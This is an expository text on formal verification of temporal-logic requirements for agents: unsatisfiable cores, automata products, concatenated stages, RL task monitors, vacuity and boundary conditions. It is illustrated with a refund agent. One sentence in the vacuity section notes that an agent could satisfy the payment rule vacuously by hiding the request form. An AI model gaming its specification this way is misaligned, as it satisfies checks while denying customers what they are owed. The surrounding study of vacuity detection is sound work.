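The core consists of Q1, the freeze and F r. Q2 is not in it, so relaxing the approval rule would not get any customer a refund. The freeze already implies Q2, because an agent that never pays cannot pay before approval. The witnesses show the result of dropping each of the three requirements in the core: a customer never gets the money, the agent pays despite the freeze, or nobody asks for a refund. The check does not determine which of these outcomes is preferable.

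Some sets of requirements have several minimal cores. If we add the rule F p, which says that every run must include a payment, then the freeze and F p form a second core with only two members, which is also the minimum core. Someone who had seen only the first core might drop Q1, which would remove the first contradiction but leave the second. Lifting the freeze would remove both contradictions.

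A core made of whole requirements may also be too coarse to show which part of a long formula causes the conflict. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas*, search for cores among the parts of formulas instead. In their hospital example, n means that a nurse checks on the patient and d means that a doctor updates the record. The rules are F n ∧ F d, G(n → X d) and G(d → X n). An infinite trace that alternates between n and d satisfies them, but no finite trace does, because each event requires the other at the next step.

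An ordinary core contains all three rules. The finer analysis yields two cores, one with only F n from the first rule and one with only F d, so weakening that rule to "at least one of the two must happen" would not remove the conflict.

To find such cores, Fionda and colleagues replace parts of the formula with fresh propositions that can take any value, and check whether the formula is still contradictory. They tested the method on 2,150 contradictory formulas, with traces of at most 64 steps and 120 seconds of processor time per formula. It found a core for 2,123 of them, while BLACK, which tries subsets of subformulas one after another, found one for 502. Limiting trace length makes the problem easier, but a trace of more than 64 steps may still satisfy a core found this way.

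### Infinite traces and the extra counter

The product of two Büchi automata should not require both to be in accepting states at the same time. Suppose the requirements are "requests keep coming", G F r, and "payments keep going out", G F p. The obvious automaton for G F r is in its accepting state just after each request, and the one for G F p just after each payment. On the trace {r},{p},{r},{p},…, both automata visit their accepting states infinitely often but never at the same time. A product that required both at once would reject this trace, even though it satisfies both requirements.

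The remedy is a counter x, which makes each state of the product a triple (s₁, s₂, x). In the compact version that Könighofer gives, x is 0 or 1 and starts at 0:

- If x = 0 and s₁ is accepting, x becomes 1 at the next step.
- If x = 1 and s₂ is accepting, x becomes 0 at the next step.
- Otherwise x stays the same.

The accepting states are those with x = 0 and s₁ accepting. After each visit to one of them, the counter can return to 0 only after the other automaton has been in an accepting state. So if a run visits these states infinitely often, both automata accept. The counter at most doubles the number of states.

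The product of Q1 and Q2 does not need the counter. An accepted trace never enters "broken", so the Q2 automaton is in an accepting state at every step, including each time the Q1 automaton returns to "nothing owed". Generalised Büchi automata avoid the counter by allowing several sets of accepting states and requiring a run to visit each set infinitely often.

A Büchi automaton accepts some trace exactly when a path from the start state reaches an accepting state that lies on a cycle. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, because there are only finitely many. The steps between the two visits form a cycle, and a run that reaches this cycle and repeats it forever is also accepting. So if the automaton accepts anything, it accepts a trace of the form v·w^ω, where v is a finite prefix and w is a finite block that repeats forever. For Q1 and Q2 with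 requests that never stop, one such trace is {a} followed by {r},{p} repeated forever.

### Checking a system against a requirement

A set of requirements can be compatible even though the agent violates them. Model checking asks whether every trace that a given system can produce satisfies a requirement, and it uses the same operation. As Mukund (1997), in *Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, explains, it is enough to show that no run of the system satisfies the negated requirement. Könighofer breaks the method into steps:

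1. Negate the requirement φ and build an automaton for ¬φ.
2. Turn the system into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the system can produce.
3. Build the product of the two.
4. If it accepts nothing, the system satisfies φ. Any trace it does accept is a counterexample.

The system must have a finite description, usually a graph in which each state is labelled with the propositions true in it. Könighofer moves each state's propositions onto the transitions leading into it and makes every state accepting.

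Suppose a hand-written refund program pays regular customers immediately but waits for approval before paying anyone else. Its complete runs include {r},{a},{p},{c} and {r},{p},{c}. The negation of Q2 is ¬a U (p ∧ ¬a), which requires a payment with no approval at or before that step. Its DFA is the one for Q2 with the accepting and non-accepting states swapped, so "broken" is the only accepting state. The product of the program and this DFA accepts {r},{p},{c}, which a programmer can replay.

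Swapping accepting and non-accepting states does not complement a Büchi automaton. On the trace {r},{p},{r},{p},…, the Q1 automaton visits both of its states infinitely often, so the swapped automaton would also accept the trace, even though the trace satisfies Q1. Correct methods for complementing Büchi automata exist, but Könighofer describes the step as very hard. Negating the formula before translating it avoids that step. For Q1, the program translates F(r ∧ G ¬p), which holds if some request has no payment at the same step or any later one.

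An infinite counterexample also has the form v·w^ω, because it comes from the same search for a cycle. If the refund program can keep asking for a clearer receipt forever, the checker might return the prefix {r} and a loop of one empty step. In this finite description, the prefix contains the unpaid request and the loop shows the behaviour that keeps it unpaid.

A specification can also take the place of the system. One specification is included in another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. This holds exactly when no trace satisfies both the first and the negation of the second. For example, the stricter approval rule ¬p W (a ∧ ¬p) requires approval at an earlier step than the payment. Its intersection with ¬Q2 is empty, so every agent that obeys the stricter rule obeys Q2. In the other direction, the check returns the one-step trace {a,p}, which satisfies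 Q2 but breaks the stricter rule. The same test can show that a new rule is redundant or, if inclusion holds both ways, that a rewritten rule means the same as the original.

In *Verification*, Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi describe the general pattern of turning questions about temporal formulas into standard questions about automata, such as whether an automaton accepts at least one input or whether one automaton's language contains another's.

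### The cost of the check

Each additional requirement multiplies the number of states. Twenty requirements with three states each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. In practice many of these are unreachable, as with Q1 to Q4, but no general method removes the problem. De Giacomo and Vardi show that satisfiability, logical implication and model checking are all PSPACE-complete for LTLf.

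Polynomial memory is enough because a search does not have to store the whole product. Each state of the twenty-fold product is a list of twenty entries, and a search can follow a path while storing only the current state and the number of steps taken. It can stop once the step count exceeds the number of states in the product. This saves memory but may not save time.

Practical solvers also try to save time by building the automaton on the fly. This helps most when a witness exists, since the search can stop as soon as it finds one. A plain search has to visit every reachable state to establish a contradiction.

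Solvers based on propositional satisfiability (SAT) can rule out many states at once. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* describes one that keeps a sequence of sets C[0], C[1], C[2], .... Each C[i] contains states from which the solver has shown that no satisfying trace can end in exactly i more steps. The formula is unsatisfiable if, for some i, every state that belongs to all of C[0] to C[i] also belongs to C[i+1]. From such a state, every next step leads to another such state, so the trace can never end successfully. In the freeze example, "owed, intact, requested" is such a state while the freeze lasts, because the trace can't end there and any step without a payment returns to the same state.

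Listing every minimal core is harder than finding one, because the number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, mus2muc, that splits the work between two solvers. The first finds minimal sets of requirements that no trace of at most k steps satisfies, starting with k = 1. The second checks whether a trace of any length satisfies each set. If none does, the set is a minimal core, because some trace of at most k steps satisfies each of its smaller subsets. If a longer trace satisfies the set, the tool raises k to the length of that trace and searches again.

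A low limit k can produce false alarms. The formulas X X X X X p and X X X X X ¬p concern the sixth step of a trace, so with k = 3 each looks impossible. Once k reaches 6, each formula has a witness, but the two together still have none. For the payment freeze, k = 1 is enough, because any two of Q1, the freeze and F r have a one-step witness, while all three together have none.

Ielo and colleagues ran the tool on 2,079 contradictory formulas from existing solver benchmarks, with a limit of 300 seconds each. It listed every minimal core for 1,273 of them, about 500 more than a general-purpose tool did. Every tool they compared found a single core in less than a second for most formulas. For some families of formulas, k never had to exceed 1, so their contradictions involved no reasoning about time, while for a family about counters k had to go as high as 41. The cores contained between 1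 and 1,000 requirements.

The tool could not finish 649 randomly generated formulas, but it still found about 2.9 million minimal cores in them. Ielo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically inspect so many. Random combinations of rules probably clash more often than rules that people write for one agent, so these counts are a poor guide to a real rulebook. The times for finding a single core are more encouraging, because a person repairing a rulebook can fix one contradiction and run the check again.

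### Explaining why one trace passes or fails

An unsatisfiable core explains why no trace can satisfy the requirements. When the requirements are compatible but a particular run breaks them, the explanation has to come from that run. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation in terms of observations, which record whether a proposition is true or false at a particular step. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of observations that guarantees the result, whatever happens elsewhere in the trace. A minimal change is a set of observations that would reverse the result if all of them were different, but not if only some of them were.

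The trace {r},{p},{a},{c} violates Q2. The only sufficient reason is that it has a payment at step 1, no approval at step 0 and no approval at step 1. Every four-step trace with these three observations violates Q2. The three minimal changes that would make the trace satisfy Q2 are removing the payment, adding an approval at step 0 and adding an approval at step 1. In general, every minimal change alters at least one observation in every sufficient reason, and a program can use this relationship to find the reasons and changes together.

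The explanations depend on which requirements the check includes. If the trace must satisfy all of Q1 to Q4, removing the payment is no longer enough, because the request would go unpaid. The repair must also either add a payment at step 2, when the approval arrives, or remove the request.

The method keeps the trace length fixed, so it never suggests adding a step. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after any low-battery warning. If the warning comes at the last step, that observation alone is a sufficient reason for failure, because no step remains in which to charge. An engineer might prefer to let the run continue so that the robot can charge.

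The method was tested on 3,422 cases from six real event logs, using rules learned from the same logs. Five of the logs came from a 2020 process-mining challenge, and the sixth was about sepsis patients. With a limit of 10 seconds of processor time per case, the program found all explanations in about 30% of cases. It took 0.09 seconds on average to find the first sufficient reason and 1.05 seconds to find the first minimal change, but in 155 cases it found no minimal change within the limit.

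The sufficient reasons were also easier to read. In the cases that finished, their median size was four to six observations, depending on the log, compared with 12 to 20 for minimal changes. A list of 20 simultaneous edits correctly shows what would have to be different, but it does little to help someone find where the run went wrong.

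## Concatenation: can one stage follow another?

Intersection applies two specifications to the same trace. Many procedures have stages instead, and each specification describes only its own part of the run. The concatenation of two languages L₁ and L₂ contains every trace that splits into a first part from L₁ and a second part from L₂:

L₁L₂ = {uv : u ∈ L₁ and v ∈ L₂}

Here uv is the trace u followed directly by the trace v, as *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) defines it for finite traces, so the two stages share no steps. Every trace in this setting has at least one step, so each stage does too.

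For example, the trace {a},{p} belongs to the concatenation of F a and F p, because {a} contains an approval and {p} contains a payment. The trace {p},{a} does not belong to it, because the trace can only be split in the middle, and then the first part contains no approval.

### "And", "then" and "not before"

An instruction such as "get approval and pay the refund" could mean any of these:

- F a ∧ F p: both events happen, in any order.
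- F(a ∧ X F p): some payment comes at a later step than some approval.
- ¬p U a: an approval happens, and no payment comes before it.

| Trace | F a ∧ F p | F(a ∧ X F p) | ¬p U a |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p},{a} | true | false | false |
| {p},{a},{p} | true | true | false |
| {a} | false | false | true |
| {a,p} | true | false | true |

F(a ∧ X F p) has the same language as the concatenation of F a and F p. It allows an early payment, because the agent can pay too soon and then pay again, as in the trace {p},{a},{p}. The formula ¬p U a rules out the early payment but does not require any payment, so a specification that must forbid early payment and also require a later one needs both formulas.

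Robot programmers face the same problem. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still lets the robot enter the office first. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules this out. The paper's catalogue of 22 patterns has separate entries for "visit", "sequenced visit" and "ordered visit". Menghi and colleagues also examined 441 mission requirements written in ordinary language and found most of them ambiguous.

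Menghi and colleagues leave the X (next) operator out of their formula for a sequenced visit. This makes no difference for a robot that cannot be in two rooms at once, but events can coincide. The one-step trace {a,p} satisfies F(a ∧ F p) but not F(a ∧ X F p). The X is essential when the same event has to happen twice, because a single payment satisfies F(p ∧ F p), while F(p ∧ X F p) requires two. They do include the X in their pattern for a minimum number of visits. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also moves to the next sub-goal one step after the agent achieves the previous one.

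### Guessing where the first stage ends

To build an automaton for a concatenation of two stages, we start with a DFA for each stage. We then add a silent move, which reads no step of the trace, from every accepting state of the first automaton to the start state of the second. A run starts in the first automaton and is accepted only if it ends in an accepting state of the second. *State Complexity of Multiple Concatenation* (Jirásek and Jirásková, 2025) uses this construction for any number of stages.

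The resulting automaton is nondeterministic. Whenever the first automaton is in an accepting state, the run can either move on to the second stage or stay in the first, and no fixed rule makes the right choice every time. Suppose the first stage must end with a closure and the second must contain exactly one payment. On the trace {c},{p},{c},{p}, moving on after the first closure leaves two payments for the second stage, while moving on after the second closure leaves one, as required. If the second stage had to contain exactly two payments, the run would instead have to move on after the first closure. The right choice after reading {c} therefore depends on later payments, so the automaton must allow both moves.

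A deterministic automaton can avoid guessing by following every possible split at once. In *The state complexities of some basic operations on regular languages*, Yu, Zhuang and Salomaa (1994) build one whose states are pairs (q, T), where q is the current state of the first automaton and T is the set of states the second could be in, given every point where the first stage might have ended. Each time the first automaton enters an accepting state, the start state of the second joins T. A pair is accepting if T contains an accepting state of the second automaton.

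This makes concatenation much more expensive than intersection. If the two automata have m and n states, the worst case for a DFA is

- m · n states for intersection
- m · 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻¹ states for concatenation, if n is at least 2

There are m · 2ⁿ pairs (q, T). The subtraction removes those that cannot occur, where the first automaton is in its accepting state but T lacks the second's start state. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some choices of the two automata, the automaton for the concatenation needs a state for every remaining pair.

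| States in first automaton | States in second automaton | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,536 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9,728 |

The order matters because only the second automaton's size is in the exponent, so a complicated first stage followed by a simple one needs far fewer states than the reverse. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of stages. For stages with three states each, the formula in Jirásek and Jirásková gives 106 states for three stages and 570 for four, compared with 27 and 81 for intersection.

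A program that only has to find a witness can skip building the DFA. It can combine the nondeterministic automaton, which has just m + n states, with the automata for other requirements and search the product as usual. It needs the DFA for operations that can give wrong results on a nondeterministic automaton, such as negating the specification by swapping accepting and non-accepting states.

### A sequence that a standing rule forbids

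If two stages are each possible on their own, they are also possible in sequence, because any trace of the first can precede any trace of the second. Conflicts come from rules that apply to the whole run. For example, stage A is any trace whose last step closes the case, and stage B is any trace that contains a payment. The standing rule Q3 forbids payment at or after closure, so A followed by B always violates it.

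| What the check combines | Result | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| A and Q3 | compatible | {c} |
| B and Q3 | compatible | {p} |
| A, B and Q3 on the same trace | compatible | {p},{c} |
| A followed by B, and Q3 | contradiction | none |
| B followed by A, and Q3 | compatible | {p},{c} |

The contradiction holds however long the stages are. Every trace of A ends with a closure, and every trace of B contains a payment, so a payment follows a closure in the combined trace. Intersecting A, B and Q3 does not reveal the problem, because intersection ignores which stage comes first.

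So a team could test a "close the case" routine and a "pay the refund" routine separately against Q3, see both pass, and still deploy them in an order that Q3 forbids. The tests miss the violation because each one starts the Q3 automaton in its "open" state. When stage B follows stage A, stage A leaves the automaton in "closed", and the payment in stage B then moves it to "broken". Formula progression gives the same result. After the step {c}, the remainder of Q3 is equivalent to G ¬p, which forbids any later payment, so stage B violates it. After {p}, the remainder is still Q3, so stage A can follow stage B.

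Testing stages separately can also raise false alarms. A stage that consists of the single step {p} violates Q2 by itself, but it is fine after a stage {a} in which the supervisor approves. {r} alone violates Q1, but {r},{p} satisfies it because the payment settles the request. Separate tests therefore can't show whether a sequence is allowed or forbidden. A reliable check intersects the standing rules with the whole concatenation, or starts each stage from the states that the rules can be in after the earlier stages.

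### Stages that never finish

A second stage can start only if the first ends after finitely many steps. Over infinite traces, no finite number of steps completes the requirement G ¬p, even if none of them includes a payment, so no stage can follow it. In a sequence of stages, only the last can be infinite.

Over finite traces, an "always" requirement can finish, but too easily, because any stretch without payments satisfies G ¬p, even a single step. Suppose someone writes the stage G ¬p followed by the stage F a to forbid payments before approval. If a trace has one empty step followed by {p},{a}, the empty step satisfies G ¬p and the rest satisfies F a, so the concatenation accepts a run in which the agent pays before approval.

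The stage needs an event that marks its end. If it requires that no payment occurs and that its last step is an approval, a payment made before any approval violates the stage and cannot be counted as part of the next one. A prohibition that should hold for the entire run, such as never disclosing a card number, should be intersected with the whole sequence, as Q3 was above, rather than placed in a stage.

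### Sequences in LDLf

LTLf has no operator for concatenation. But De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf is as expressive as star-free expressions, which combine languages by choice, concatenation and complement. So if two LTLf formulas each describe a stage, some LTLf formula describes the first stage followed by the second. Someone still has to find that formula, and it may look quite different from the original two.

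In LDLf, which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators, the formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is already a sequence: ρ describes the first stage and φ the rest of the trace. The two orders of the example become

- A followed by B: ⟨true* ; c⟩ F p
- B followed by A: ⟨true* ; p ; true*⟩ (c ∧ ¬X true)

¬X true means there is no next step, so the closure comes last. Each further stage requires only another semicolon. De Giacomo and Vardi write "φ₁ and then φ₂" as the regular expression true* ; φ₁ ; true* ; φ₂ ; true*.

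A test inside a path expression can constrain the trace beyond the stage that contains it. In ⟨(G ¬p)? ; true* ; c⟩ F p, the test forbids payments until the end of the trace, not just during the first stage, which contradicts F p. The expression (¬p)* ; (c ∧ ¬p) limits the prohibition to the first stage, and the formula ⟨(¬p)* ; (c ∧ ¬p)⟩ F p has the witness {c},{p}.

Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, let users put an NFA in place of the regular expression. An NFA can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent regular expression, yet deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for LDLf. They also found that the published translation from LDLf to automata loops forever on expressions such as q**, which repeat something that can itself match an empty stretch. A goal that repeats an optional stage could trigger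 this problem, but converting the path expression to an NFA first avoids it.

### SPECTRL: compiling a sequence into a monitor

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A task with several stages is awkward to express as a reward, partly because the agent must remember which stages it has finished. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a language called SPECTRL for this purpose. Its specifications have the grammar

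φ ::= achieve b | φ ensuring b | φ ; φ | φ or φ

where b is a condition on the current state. "Achieve b" means that b holds at some step, and "φ ensuring b" means that the run satisfies φ and b holds throughout. The semicolon is concatenation, and "or" offers a choice. There is no freestanding "always": "ensuring" can only accompany a task, and every task contains something to achieve, so every stage can finish.

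The placement of brackets determines how long a prohibition lasts. If we treat "no payment now" as a condition, (achieve a ensuring ¬p) ; achieve p forbids payment until the agent has an approval and then requires a payment. Moving the bracket gives (achieve a ; achieve p) ensuring ¬p, which is a contradiction.

Even a prohibition that covers the whole task ends when the task ends. Under the definition in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), an infinite run satisfies a SPECTRL specification if some finite prefix does. The first step of a run that starts with {c},{p} is such a prefix for "achieve c ensuring ¬p", so the run satisfies that specification even though it violates Q3.

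The compiler turns a specification into a task monitor, an automaton with extra registers that store real numbers. The registers record how well the run meets each condition, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle so far. The compiler builds the monitor from the inside out:

- For "achieve b", it creates two states, with a transition from "not yet" to "done" that is available when b holds.
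- For "ensuring b", it adds a register that keeps the lowest value of b so far. A run can earn a positive reward only if that value stays above zero.
- For "or", it merges the start states of the two monitors.
- For the semicolon, it links the final states of the first monitor to the second, provided the run has met the first stage's conditions.

Moving between stages should take no time, so the compiler links each final state of the first monitor to the states directly after the second monitor's start state. This has the same effect as a silent move, whereas a link to the start state itself would use up a step.

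The monitor still allows a stage to end at more than one step, and SPECTRL leaves that choice to the policy, the learned rule that picks the robot's actions. At each step the policy chooses both a movement and a monitor transition. This avoids the exponential set of possibilities in a DFA, but the policy has to learn when to start the next stage.

Another approach is to wait until the run is over and look for the best split. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, use specifications whose "sequence" node searches the trace for a split between two stages. The search also shows which part of the run belongs to which stage, so an engineer can see where a policy fails. They note that the search can require a lot of computation on long traces.

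Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that moves in a plane and must reach up to five targets in order while avoiding an obstacle. The success rate came close to 100% in all five training runs with up to three targets, and in four of the five with four or five targets. Two earlier methods did poorly with three or more targets because their policies received only the robot's current state as input. The right direction from a given point also depends on which targets the robot has already visited, which SPECTRL's monitor records. Partial credit for finished stages was also important, because without it the robot could not learn until it completed the whole sequence by chance.

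Later comparisons were less favourable. In the 2021 work, SPECTRL's performance fell quickly as specifications grew, while a new method that planned over the stages needed only roughly linearly more training data. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained SPECTRL on a sequence of just two targets in a small grid, and it never succeeded in 20 training runs, while a method based on limit-deterministic Büchi automata reached 95%. However, they describe their SPECTRL baseline's reward as sparse, whereas the original gave partial credit. On all six of their tasks, this baseline scored within two percentage points of one that rewarded only completion of the whole task. Its poor performance was therefore probably due more to the lack of partial credit than to the language or its monitor.

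## Requirements that conflict only in some circumstances

A set of requirements can pass a consistency check and still be impossible to follow in some circumstances. Q1 (a payment after every request) and the payment freeze, G ¬p, are compatible only as long as nobody asks for a refund. A checker that reports them as compatible is correct, but its report leaves out the important case, where a customer asks for a refund and the agent cannot satisfy both.

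### Vacuous satisfaction

A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a rule that every request must be followed by an acknowledgment. A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule, whatever it does about acknowledgments. They cite researchers at IBM in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

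The test is simple when the suspect part occurs only once in the formula. We replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and check the system again. If the system still passes, that part was irrelevant. In Q1, replacing F p with "false" gives G(r → false), which is the same as G ¬r. So a system that satisfies Q1 does so vacuously if none of its runs contains a request. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that uses this shortcut by also checking G ¬α for every requirement of the form G(α → β).

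The definition is harder to state precisely when the same part occurs several times. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that, under the original definition, adding unrelated propositions to the model can change the verdict. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) shows that looking for several irrelevant parts at once and finding unsatisfiable cores can each be reduced to the other.

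Learned behaviour can be vacuous too. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid holes. If it enters a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and get the same score, but one passes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". To tell them apart, Bacchiani makes "reset" impossible in the formula and checks whether each path still satisfies it. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that pass this stricter check. A refund agent could get a high vacuity score on Q1 by making the request form hard to find.

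*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checking is standard in commercial model checkers, but that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written tests and commands used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

When we compare requirements before any system exists, we can similarly test them by adding the trigger and looking for a witness again. Q1 and the freeze have no witness once we add F r, so the two rules are compatible only vacuously. But this test can also miss conflicts. Q1 and Q2 (no payment before the first approval) pass it with the witness {r},{a},{p}, but the agent cannot obey both if the supervisor never approves anything.

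### Boundary conditions

In 1998 Axel van Lamsweerde, Robert Darimont and Emmanuel Letier gave a definition for conflicts of this kind. They worked in requirements engineering, which separates goals, the things a system should achieve, from domain properties, the facts about its surroundings. A formula B is a boundary condition for a set of goals if it meets three clauses:

- **Inconsistency:** no trace satisfies the domain properties, all the goals and B.
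- **Minimality:** if we drop any one goal, some trace satisfies the rest together with the domain properties and B.
- **Non-triviality:** B is not equivalent to the negation of all the goals taken together.

For Q1 and Q2, let B be F r ∧ G ¬a, which means that a request arrives and approval never comes. This example has no domain properties.

B is inconsistent with the two goals. Given the request, Q1 requires the agent to pay at the same step or later. But no approval ever comes, so Q2 forbids payment at every step.

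The conflict is also minimal, because dropping either requirement removes it. Without Q2, the agent can pay without approval, as in the trace {r},{p}, and without Q1, it can leave the customer waiting, as in {r}.

Finally, B is not trivial. The trace {r},{a} violates Q1, so it satisfies ¬(Q1 ∧ Q2), but it contains an approval and therefore does not satisfy B.

Minimality excludes ¬Q1 as a boundary condition, because ¬Q1 contradicts Q1 even after we drop Q2. Non-triviality excludes ¬(Q1 ∧ Q2), which would otherwise qualify but means only that at least one requirement is violated. The definition also covers the payment freeze, where F r is a boundary condition for Q1 and G ¬p.

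Whether a formula qualifies as a boundary condition depends on which goals we include. If we include all of Q1 to Q4, F r ∧ G ¬a fails the minimality clause, because Q1 and Q2 still conflict when Q3 is dropped. We can avoid this by checking two goals at a time and treating the others as domain properties. For Q1 and Q3 (no payment at or after closure), this gives another boundary condition, F(c ∧ F r), in which a customer asks for a refund at or after closure. The agent can avoid closing a case while a request is open, but it can't stop the customer from writing again. A boundary condition describes a situation but doesn't establish whether an uncooperative environment can force the agent into it.

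### The mine pump

The standard example in this literature is a controller for a pump in a mine. One sensor detects high water (h) and another detects methane (m). The controller decides whether the pump is on. It has two goals:

- G(h → X on): if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- G(m → X ¬on): if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.

The first goal prevents flooding and the second prevents an explosion. A controller can meet both, for instance when the water stays low. But if high water and methane occur at the same step, the pump would have to be both on and off at the next one. The boundary condition is therefore F(h ∧ m). It is minimal because the controller could switch the pump on if the methane goal were removed, or off if the flooding goal were removed. It is also non-trivial, because a controller can break one of the goals in a run where high water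 and methane never coincide.

Some versions add the domain property that if the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the next step. This makes long floods less likely but does not remove the conflict, because methane can still appear when the water is high.

### From templates to genetic search

The 1998 method matched goals against a few fixed templates, each with a ready-made boundary condition. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) replaced the templates with a tableau, a graph that represents every way of satisfying a formula. To build it, a program splits each goal into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on, and deletes the parts that contradict themselves. Any situation the remaining graph does not cover violates the goals, so the program takes the negation of the surviving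 states as a candidate boundary condition and checks whether it is minimal.

The paper's drawing for the mine pump leaves out the one-step delay and shows three kinds of state that satisfy both goals: neither high water nor methane, no methane with the pump on, and no high water with the pump off. At least one goal fails when there is high water with methane, high water with the pump off, or methane with the pump on. Only high water with methane is a real conflict, because in the other two situations the controller may simply have violated one goal.

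The tableau method handles only certain kinds of goals, and building its graph can take a long time. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) instead evolves candidate formulas. The search starts with every subformula of the goals and domain properties, along with their negations. It then combines formulas, swaps parts between them and changes individual operators. A candidate earns one point for inconsistency, up to one point for minimality (divided equally among the goals), half a point for non-triviality and a small bonus for being short. The highest-scoring candidates go on to the next round.

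The search found at least one boundary condition in each of 16 case studies, though not in every run. On the mine pump, it succeeded in all ten runs and took two seconds on average to find the first condition. In the slowest case, a protocol for sharing a resource by priority, it took more than nine hours to reach its best result. The tableau method exceeded its three-hour limit on the larger specifications. Genetic search can miss boundary conditions, and its results are only as reliable as the solver that checks the three clauses.

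It also produces too many boundary conditions. In *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021) ran it on 16 case studies and got results for ten, with averages ranging from 28 to 64 boundary conditions depending on the case. The usual filter removes any condition that implies another, which cut the mine pump's average from about 41 to 4.5. Luo and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which also removes a condition if it no longer qualifies once the situations in another condition are ruled out. This cut the average to 1.4 for the mine pump and to at most 2.6 for every case.

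### SyntacBC and the trouble with the definition

Other work sped up the search. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021), for example, uses local search. In *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022), Xia, Li and colleagues showed that a program can find boundary conditions with almost no search. Their first method, SyntacBC, starts from the negation of all the goals, meaning that the system breaks goal 1, or goal 2, and so on. It replaces one of these alternatives with a narrower case that is still compatible with the domain properties and the other goals. They prove that the result is always a boundary condition, provided no goal follows from the rest.

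For the refund agent, the negation of Q1 is F(r ∧ G ¬p): some request never leads to a payment. A narrower case is r ∧ G ¬p, in which the request comes at the first step. SyntacBC's recipe then gives

(r ∧ G ¬p) ∨ ¬Q2

This meets all three clauses. It is inconsistent with the goals because each half breaks one of them. It is minimal because {r} satisfies it together with Q2, and {p} satisfies it together with Q1. It is not trivial because it leaves out runs where an unpaid request comes later. But an engineer who reads it learns only that the agent has either failed to pay a customer or paid without approval, and not that the missing approval forces the agent to choose.

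Xia and colleagues object that most computed boundary conditions, including those from earlier methods, have this defect. The non-triviality clause rules out the plain negation of the goals but allows a slightly altered copy of it. The filters make this worse because they favour conditions that cover more situations. Once SyntacBC's results are among the candidates, both filters favour them over F(h ∧ m), the one condition that explains the mine pump's problem.

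The second method, SemanticBC, looks for a run in which the agent has to choose which of two goals to break. For each pair of goals, it builds one automaton for runs that break only the first goal and another for runs that break only the second. It then looks for two runs, one from each automaton, that differ only in the value of one proposition at one step, and merges them by leaving that value unspecified.

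For the refund agent, the trace {r},{p} breaks only Q2 and the trace {r} breaks only Q1, where both traces continue with empty steps. They differ only in whether the agent pays at the second step. Merging them gives a run with a request and no approval that leaves payment undecided, and the agent breaks a rule whether or not it pays. This run is one instance of F r ∧ G ¬a. It shows that a request without approval causes the conflict, and that the conflict affects the decision whether to pay.

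Xia and colleagues compared both methods with Luo and colleagues' version of the genetic search, which filters conditions as it finds them. The table gives running times in seconds for five of their 15 cases.

| Case | Filtered genetic search | SyntacBC | SemanticBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 1,318 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Elevator | 1,610 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| London Ambulance Service | 201 (found none) | 0.020 | 0.047 |
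| Prioritised arbiter | 703 | 0.144 | 37.4 |
| Lift controller | 4,150 | 3.58 | 284 |

They report a speed-up of more than a thousand times for SyntacBC. SyntacBC is far faster, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because the genetic search keeps running after its first success. In the 2018 tests, that first success took only seconds on the mine pump.

Their theory also showed that the genetic search had wrongly reported boundary conditions in two cases, including the lift controller. In each, one goal follows from the others, so dropping it can never restore consistency and the full set of goals has no boundary condition. Xia and colleagues attribute the error to a bug in the search's solver. SemanticBC still finds conflicts in these cases because it considers smaller sets of goals.

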